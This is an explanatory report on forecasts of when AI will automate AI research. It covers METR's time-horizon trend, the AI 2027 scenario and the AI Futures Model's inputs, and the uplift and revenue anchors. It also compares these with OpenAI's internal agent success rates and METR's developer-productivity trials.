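Even when AI systems do research, halving the growth in compute halves the growth of the time horizon. A 1% gain in algorithms adds 1% to research labour, which produces a further gain of only 0.64%. Each round of gains is smaller than the last, so the feedback cannot sustain progress without more compute.

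The result changes if better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable. The feedback sustains itself if a 1% gain in algorithms raises effective research labour by more than about 1.6%. Horizons could then grow faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, and Whitfill and colleagues' delays would no longer apply. Nobody has measured that effect well, and the threshold is based on two rough estimates for one company, 0.67 and 0.95.

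The calculation also assumes that extra labour can make up for missing compute. If researchers must wait for large experiments to finish, adding AI researchers will mostly leave more experiments waiting to run. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute goes into training, based on an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used most of it in 2024. The large share used by experiments could mean that they are the main constraint on research, or that cheap compute has let researchers run many they could do without.

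METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the company's speed-up to AI assistance rather than faster growth in compute, which suggests that AI labour plays some role. But a one-time gain from better assistants could produce that speed-up without any self-sustaining feedback. Forecasters who want to include the feedback, as the AI Futures Project does in its AI Futures Model, must therefore estimate how much more research gets done as AI improves. Neither the time horizon nor the compute record measures this.

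## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: from time horizon to automated coding

The AI Futures Project built that feedback into *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, the leading AI company automates its coding in 2027, and its research then speeds up. The authors later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ because their distribution has a long tail of late dates.

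In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give the calculation behind the date. They forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run. They reached their dates by two methods.

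### Extending the horizon trend

One method extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for the whole job. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's figures of seven months for the period since 2019 and 3.5 months for the period since 2024. They add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models in-house than those METR has measured.

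Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are cleaner than real projects and the people METR timed were slower than a company's own engineers. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% probability to steady doublings, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were similar. The table shows the dates calculated from the two medians, without adjusting for cost, in-house models or any speed-up from AI itself. The calculation uses a 2,000-hour working year, as Lifland and Jurkovic do.

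| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Steady 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (240 hours) | 9.9 | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

The longer requirement, a horizon over 80 times as long, delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling is shorter than the last. In the second case, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 and passes every finite threshold before then.

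The same arithmetic makes the starting horizon almost irrelevant. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been one second instead of 15 minutes, shrinking doubling times would have delayed the ten-year horizon by only five months. In May 2025, Lifland responded to this kind of objection by arguing that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also give less probability to shrinking doubling times. He replaced the fixed probability with one that rises as horizons get longer.

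### Adding up the gaps between a benchmark and a job

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that people have worked on for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 on the best of several attempts. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person would get. An S-curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

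An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be unable to do all of an engineer's job, so the forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
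| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, without tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians, in months** | **43** | **33** | **75** |

The horizon and cost estimates had better data behind them than the others. For work without tests, Lifland guessed that an AI unable to keep its best attempt would lose 1 to 18 months of progress, and that this loss was 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to check. He also guessed that crossing the earlier gaps would already have solved most of the problem. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine these ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed roughly right.

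The simulation then shortens the total, because AI speeds up research while the gaps are closing. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5. A bug made the program miscalculate the multipliers for intermediate systems. For a system halfway between one with a multiplier of 1.1 and one with a multiplier of 8.5, it used 3.06 instead of 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the mistake in December 2025 and estimated that it shifted the median by about nine months.

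| Median year for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the horizon | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark plus gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland trusts the method with gaps more, because it makes explicit what the other method includes in the required horizon. FutureSearch also endorsed it, and *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* praises it for splitting the problem into parts that forecasters can estimate separately. But the list of parts may be incomplete. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep finding new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the real job. The row for overlooked gaps allows for such omissions, but nobody can measure how large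 the allowance should be.

In May 2025 Lifland revised both calculations. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the method that extends the time horizon, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the method that adds up the gaps. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which alone added 13 months to the horizon method's median.

### titotal's critique of the curves

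In 2025, the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines forecast. It shows that many very different curves fit METR's results, so the data alone can't justify the one that reaches a superhuman coder in 2027. Titotal also questions the S-curve for RE-Bench, whose ceiling the forecasters had to guess, and finds that the forecast's saturation dates don't match the horizons its other method would give for the same period.

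Lifland and his co-authors apologised for posting a chart on social media that didn't resemble the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They agreed that the ceiling was a guess but thought a guess was better than no fit. They also accepted that the method with gaps might work better without RE-Bench.

They also dropped one of their arguments that doubling times would shrink, which was that companies now release models sooner after training them. The delay was as little as a month for xAI's Grok 3, compared with a rumoured seven months for GPT-4. But shorter delays bunch the release dates together, so the public trend looks steeper than the progress inside the companies.

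The main disagreement remains despite these concessions. One defender of the forecast replied that nobody had claimed the data fit only one curve, and that AI progress has followed neat curves remarkably often. The second point is a reasonable argument for extrapolating, but it favours a constant doubling time over a shrinking one. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

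### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single simulation, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can take over an AI company's coding work. This is less demanding than a superhuman coder, because it only has to match what the human staff could do without AI. The model's structure is a loop:

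**effective compute → time horizon → automated coder → faster research → effective compute**

As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on effective compute rather than the date. The forecaster chooses the horizon an automated coder needs, and the model calculates the effective compute required to reach it.

Whitfill and colleagues' main model did not include labour as an input to software research. Here labour is an input alongside compute for experiments, and it includes AI systems, which write a growing share of the code. Each further speedup in coding helps less, because the supply of chips still limits experiments.

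The model therefore also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Once an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep progress going when chips are scarce. With Lifland's median estimates, improvements in taste alone would not make progress accelerate, since each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, but the doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations.

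The new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. The time horizon method of April 2025 had given January 2027, using median inputs and assuming that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. The table lists the reasons the AI Futures Project gives for the five-year difference.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
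| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for the horizon | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this change came from METR's measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. Nearly all the rest came from changes in how the forecasters modelled research. Both versions used the time horizon as the bridge variable, so the change shows how much a forecast date can depend on modelling steps other than the measured trend.

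The forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for an automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, and put the 90th percentile at 2085.

### The doubling difficulty growth factor

One input decides whether the horizon grows exponentially. The doubling difficulty growth factor, written *g* here, is the amount of progress in effective compute that each doubling of the horizon takes, relative to the doubling before it. If *g* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount. If *g* is 0.9, each takes 10% less than the last. If the first doubling takes an amount *d* of progress, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, then *n* doublings take

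$$d\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{\,n-1}) = d\,\frac{1-g^{\,n}}{1-g}$$

When *g* is below 1, the total never exceeds *d*/(1 − *g*), regardless of the number of doublings. When *g* is above 1, the later doublings account for most of the total, which grows very quickly as the number of doublings increases.

A co-author of METR's 2025 paper warned that this input can move the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. A simplified calculation shows why. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes at the end of 2025 and uses the 5.5-month doubling time and three-year horizon requirement that Kokotajlo then assumed. Reaching three years takes 13.7 doublings. The calculation assumes that effective compute grows steadily, with no speed-up from AI.

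| *g* | Time for all 13.7 doublings | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 years | 2028 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 years | 2029 |
| 1.0 | 6.3 years | 2032 |
| 1.1 | 12.3 years | 2038 |
| 1.2 | 25.6 years | 2051 |

METR's data can't narrow this range much. A curve with *g* at 0.9 reaches its third doubling after 14.9 months, and one with *g* at 1.0 after 16.5 months. That difference is too small to detect in measurements that may be off by a factor of two. Yet the two curves reach the required horizon almost three years apart.

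Kokotajlo expects *g* to be below 1 because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. With *g* set to 1 and his other inputs unchanged, the full model gave 2034, five years later than his usual result. When the doubling time was also set to four months, it gave 2030.

The theoretical argument is weaker under METR's definition of the horizon. METR counts how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. By METR's method, the people it timed had a horizon of about 90 minutes. An AI could therefore beat every human at every task length and still have a finite horizon.

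One reader objected that an infinite horizon might be an artifact of the measurement, just as a ratio becomes infinite when its denominator reaches zero, and that the AI's usefulness to researchers might grow no faster than before. The group replied that a very long horizon is itself direct evidence of an automated coder. That is plausible, but it holds only if the forecaster has chosen the right horizon as the threshold for automated coding.

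### How long a horizon is enough

Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether automated coding would require a one-month 80% horizon or a hundred-year one. METR's tasks offer little guidance because none involves working with colleagues or talking to a manager. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do an employee's job alone for three years, or that it can do the job for that long with the usual supervision.

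Automation also doesn't increase in simple proportion to time horizon. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways and take up more of its supervisor's time whenever it does need help. To calculate the gain from longer horizons, researchers would have to record how long engineers spend instructing an AI, waiting for it and checking its work on tasks of different lengths.

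In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, because new models had stayed on METR's faster trend. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

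The doubling time affects the forecast more than the new requirement does, though the requirement attracts attention because it seems arbitrary. In the simplified calculation with *g* at 0.9, a one-year requirement brings the automated coder forward by about two months, while a four-month doubling time brings it forward by eleven. With *g* at 1, the two changes bring it forward by about nine months and 21 months, respectively.

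### Replacing the horizon with uplift and revenue

By August the group had decided that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a guide to automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two of them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how fast the doubling time will shrink.

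Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess, uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would bring uplift to 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

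This threshold is easier to defend than a required horizon, since an AI that can replace the coding staff must by definition make coding much faster. Errors in the threshold also change the forecast date less. If the true threshold is 40, the date moves by only about five months.

The starting value is the weak point. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but considers its study biased downwards because developers who expected to gain a lot from AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. The table combines Kokotajlo's threshold with these starting values and two doubling times. The shorter doubling time is the group's estimate from Anthropic's surveys, corrected for an unusually strong model.

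| Uplift in August 2026 | Excess doubles every 5 months | Excess doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group suspects that employees overestimate the uplift, but argues that a constant bias wouldn't explain three and a half doublings.

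METR had already used a similar idea. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in February, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research and development. It tracks the effect of AI on research labour directly and so needs no required horizon. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work, people have only 1 − *f* left to do, and the uplift *u* is

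$$u = \frac{1}{1-f}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u - 1 = \frac{f}{1-f}$$

The excess therefore equals the odds that AI does a given piece of work. If the odds double at a steady rate, AI's share of the work follows an S-curve. An uplift of 2 means AI does half the work, 5 means 80%, and Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 means 95%.

A forecast that leaves out the time horizon doesn't need the doubling difficulty growth factor, the input that can move the predicted date by more than twenty years. It needs today's share of automated work and how fast that share rises as models improve. Researchers can estimate both from transcripts of engineers using AI, from controlled studies, or by asking staff.

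In the simpler version, the automated share of work also follows an S-curve that levels off at 100%. People therefore always keep some of the work, and going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%. The AI Futures Project finds this unrealistic, so its full model uses a curve that would level off above 100%. The share then reaches 100% at a definite date, and uplift grows faster than exponentially shortly before it. Close to full automation, this curve shortens the forecast much as a *g* below 1 does, but by less.

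The group's other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extends this relation and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers, as well as on capability. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, and the group assumed that growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

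Each author weights the three anchors (time horizon, uplift and revenue), usually favouring uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The anchors also share one projection of effective compute, so an error in it would shift all three dates together.

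The new co-author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. All three authors' forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

### Grading the scenario against events

The AI Futures Project also checks how closely events have followed AI 2027, and in February 2026 it published grades for the scenario's 2025 predictions. Because the scenario gives monthly figures, the project can compare the speed of real progress with the scenario's. In April 2026 it estimated that progress was at 65% of the scenario's speed. In August its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

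The scenario did well on AI coding, which it made the theme of early 2026. It put Chinese models about six months behind the leaders, while the capability index suggests about four. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened as far as the authors could tell. They judged the leading companies' security to be worse than predicted. The scenario's largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey they used.

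The percentage depends a good deal on the authors' choices. In August they removed the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. The percentage also measures progress against the scenario, which was faster than the authors' median forecasts. Progress at three quarters of the scenario's speed would still be faster than Lifland expected in April 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

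### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's review of Anthropic changed this assessment within three months. Its central estimates are that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, which implies that AI had multiplied progress by roughly 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

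Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity, because chips limit how much extra labour can achieve. In 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that engineers who got 50% more done might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, and they counted algorithms as half of all progress.

The AI Futures Model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress, fewer than 4% of its simulations had AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, but now all the authors expected one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

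They supported this with several quick calculations.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
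| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software can improve itself without more chips | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Three of the six methods use Anthropic's reports about its own work or METR's estimate for the company, so the agreement among the six is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The 1.7 is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3, AI would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.2.

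The filtered simulations need particular caution. Filtering is appropriate if the model's structure is sound and only its inputs are uncertain, but an outcome to which the model gave such a low probability may mean that the structure is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations would have the same error. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, already moves the date later, since it implies that AI's contribution has been growing more slowly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

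Others draw less dramatic conclusions from the same evidence. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thought METR's finding should have surprised few people, because six weeks earlier the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

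## Success rates and speed-ups in real work

The forecasts for 2027 extrapolate benchmark results, staff surveys and METR's estimate for a single company. In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish more direct evidence of how often its agents succeed at tasks that its own researchers give them. OpenAI groups those tasks by how long a person would need to do them, the same unit that METR uses, so the figures can be used to test what a benchmark horizon means in practice.

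### How OpenAI counts a success

The September post covers coding agents from January to July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of researchers' sessions and grouped the tasks by their estimated human time. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researchers" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

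Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours work that is easy to check, a bias METR's suite shares. The sample also misses tasks researchers kept for themselves because they expected the agent to fail. Both omissions should make the agents look better than they would on a random sample of research work.

Tasks also counted as successes when the agent had help, and in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. Yet the same post announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows human help and sets no minimum success rate, so a system could meet it while failing most of the multi-day tasks.

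Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that an OpenAI update published on 18 November estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

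| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Success rates vary similarly across broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents succeed most often when they produce an answer or a status report, and least often when other software has to run on what they build.

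OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in the tasks that researchers delegate. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the models don't improve. Researchers who come to trust agents may also delegate harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the rate. The September post reports that staff delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time, which suggests that the second effect is real, but nobody has measured either effect. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same.

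### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that the best-known forecasts badly overestimate AI. He calculates the length of the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside two companies, and gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, which covers only one period.

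He compares these with the horizons that forecasters infer from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that a five-point rise in the index doubles the 80% horizon. The inferred 80% horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his figure. By the same comparison, the AI 2027 scenario's figure is more than 100 times too high.

Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards because some failures come from ambiguous or impossible requests and from faults in the tools that the agents use. The adjustment favours the agents, and he reports that the uncertainty in it doesn't change his conclusions much.

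Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, which is about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam's stronger objection to the scenario is therefore that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If that continues, the gap will keep widening.

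OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If tasks of two to four hours take 2.8 hours on average and tasks of four to eight hours take 5.7, the rates give two points for each month, just enough to fit METR's logistic curve. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation assuming that one task in ten was impossible, so agents could succeed at 90% of tasks at most.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
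|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, a tenth of tasks impossible | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 80% horizon, a tenth of tasks impossible | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |

The 50% horizon has grown almost as fast as METR's. The 80% horizon has grown much more slowly, as Naam claims, because the October curve is flatter than the March one. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the curve implies that they improved little on short ones.

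But the 80% figures are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those used in the calculation. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. The 16-minute figure for October equals Naam's, but his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't, so the match doesn't confirm either figure.

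The assumption about impossible tasks changes the result even more. An agent that must succeed 80% of the time can fail only one task in five. If half of those failures come from bad requests and broken tools, which a better model can't fix, the 80% horizon will grow slowly however fast models improve. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to such failures. Naam's finding of slow growth may therefore partly reflect how researchers assign work, which also limits what AI contributes but is a separate problem from weak models.

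A mixture of easy and hard work also shortens an 80% horizon. If agents had a 50% horizon of eight hours on half of a company's tasks and 15 minutes on the other half, with a slope of 1 in METR's formula for both, their 80% horizon over all the tasks would be only about nine minutes. Their 80% horizon on the easier half would be two hours, so a researcher who could tell the two kinds of work apart could delegate two-hour tasks from that half with 80% reliability. OpenAI's success rates range from 25% to 79% by type of work, so its work may be a similar mixture, in which case an average over all tasks would understate what agents are already useful for.

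### Whose time counts

METR and OpenAI may measure their horizons against different kinds of workers. METR says on its page for the series that its human times are for newcomers to a project, such as new hires or freelance contractors. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and Naam allows for a gap of up to tenfold.

If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, METR's horizons need to be divided by 5 to 18 before the two are compared. The Information reported a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which becomes 2.2 to 8 hours for an experienced OpenAI employee. OpenAI's October success rates imply a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, or three hours if a tenth of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark and workplace results are therefore just about compatible at a 50% success rate.

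At an 80% success rate, a tenfold correction for insiders reduces Naam's 33-fold difference to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. Some of the remaining difference comes from extrapolation. Naam's comparison uses an inferred nine-hour horizon for the models at OpenAI, whereas the longest 80% horizon on the version of METR's chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

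This defence of the benchmark assumes that the time estimates are for someone who already knows the code, which outsiders can't check. In the September post, OpenAI defines a task's length as the estimated time a human would take, but doesn't specify how well that person knows the company's code. If the estimates are closer to a newcomer's time, the correction doesn't apply and almost all of Naam's gap remains.

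Errors in METR's measurements of how long tasks take people could also shift the comparison. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%, which slightly widens Naam's gap.

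However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had timed stronger people on its harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time. Apart from that possibility, errors in the human times can't explain a difference in growth.

### When an unreliable agent saves time

Even an accurate workplace horizon doesn't show how much faster people work. A researcher who delegates a task has to write instructions and check the result. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the task. Suppose it would take the researcher *t* hours alone, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing and checking take *s* hours. If failed attempts are worthless, the expected time is

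$$s + (1-p)\,t$$

Delegating saves time only when *s* is less than *pt*. The table applies this to a three-hour task, using OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four hours.

| Time spent instructing and checking | Expected time at 23% success (March) | Expected time at 46% success (October) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 3 hours 4 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
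| 90 minutes | 3 hours 49 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

With 45 minutes of supervision, the March agent slows the researcher down slightly, while the October agent saves a fifth of the researcher's time. With 90 minutes, both make the researcher slower. Checking time matters as much as the success rate, and OpenAI's staff report that it can be considerable. TechRadar's account of the November update describes work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

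The formula underestimates the speed-up because a failed attempt may still produce useful code. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and those who can guess which ones an agent will complete gain more than the average success rate would imply.

METR's first developer trial found that between February and June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 20% longer over their tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The best models of those months had 50% horizons of one to two hours on METR's task suite. A forecaster who took that to mean the models could do an hour or two of a programmer's work would have expected a clear speed-up.

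A 20% slowdown is an uplift of about 0.83 on the AI Futures Project's measure. The project extrapolates uplift minus 1, which was negative in that trial, so steady doubling could not have started from there. But the developers were an unusual group, because they were experienced and would have lost the most from an assistant that needed supervision.

### Why the follow-up trial failed

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but in February 2026 Becker and colleagues concluded that the trial's data did not reliably show the effect of AI. The main reason is that a randomised trial needs people who will do some of their work without AI, and more and more developers refused.

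Developers who refuse to take part probably gain the most from AI, so their absence biases the result downwards. Suppose AI cuts working time by 50% for five developers and by 10% for another five, an average saving of 30%. If four of the first five refuse, the trial measures an average saving of 17%. METR notes that some participants also kept particular tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up, which lowers the measured saving too.

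Becker and colleagues name two more problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and some developers now ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to define. A developer who supervises three tasks in parallel for two hours may record two hours for each, or six in total.

METR believes that recent models speed developers up materially, so its uplift range of 1.04 to 1.2 is best read as a lower bound. The tools went from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up within about a year, but the trial that was researchers' best way to measure the size of the speed-up no longer works.

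OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, each does the work of about 1.7 people. That is close to the twofold uplift that Kokotajlo assumed for August 2026 and far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in April.

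People probably exaggerate less when asked what they would trade than when asked how much faster they feel. Their answers are still opinions, and a team whose experiments are waiting for chips may not lose much by giving up colleagues. Infobae reports another poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

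### More activity, and how much more progress

At OpenAI, agents ran for the equivalent of 0.5 eight-hour days per researcher per day in May and 5.7 in October. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from about $1,500 in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Researchers also wrote code faster and ran more experiments each, though the company's computing power also grew.

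Results have grown much less than agent running time, which rose elevenfold in five months. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the iXBT article. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

The comparison may understate the agents' effect, because a model released in September reflects research from months earlier, when agents did much less. Any large effect of the autumn's activity would appear only in later models. But OpenAI doesn't expect progress to rise in proportion to activity. In its September post, it says the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the constraint.

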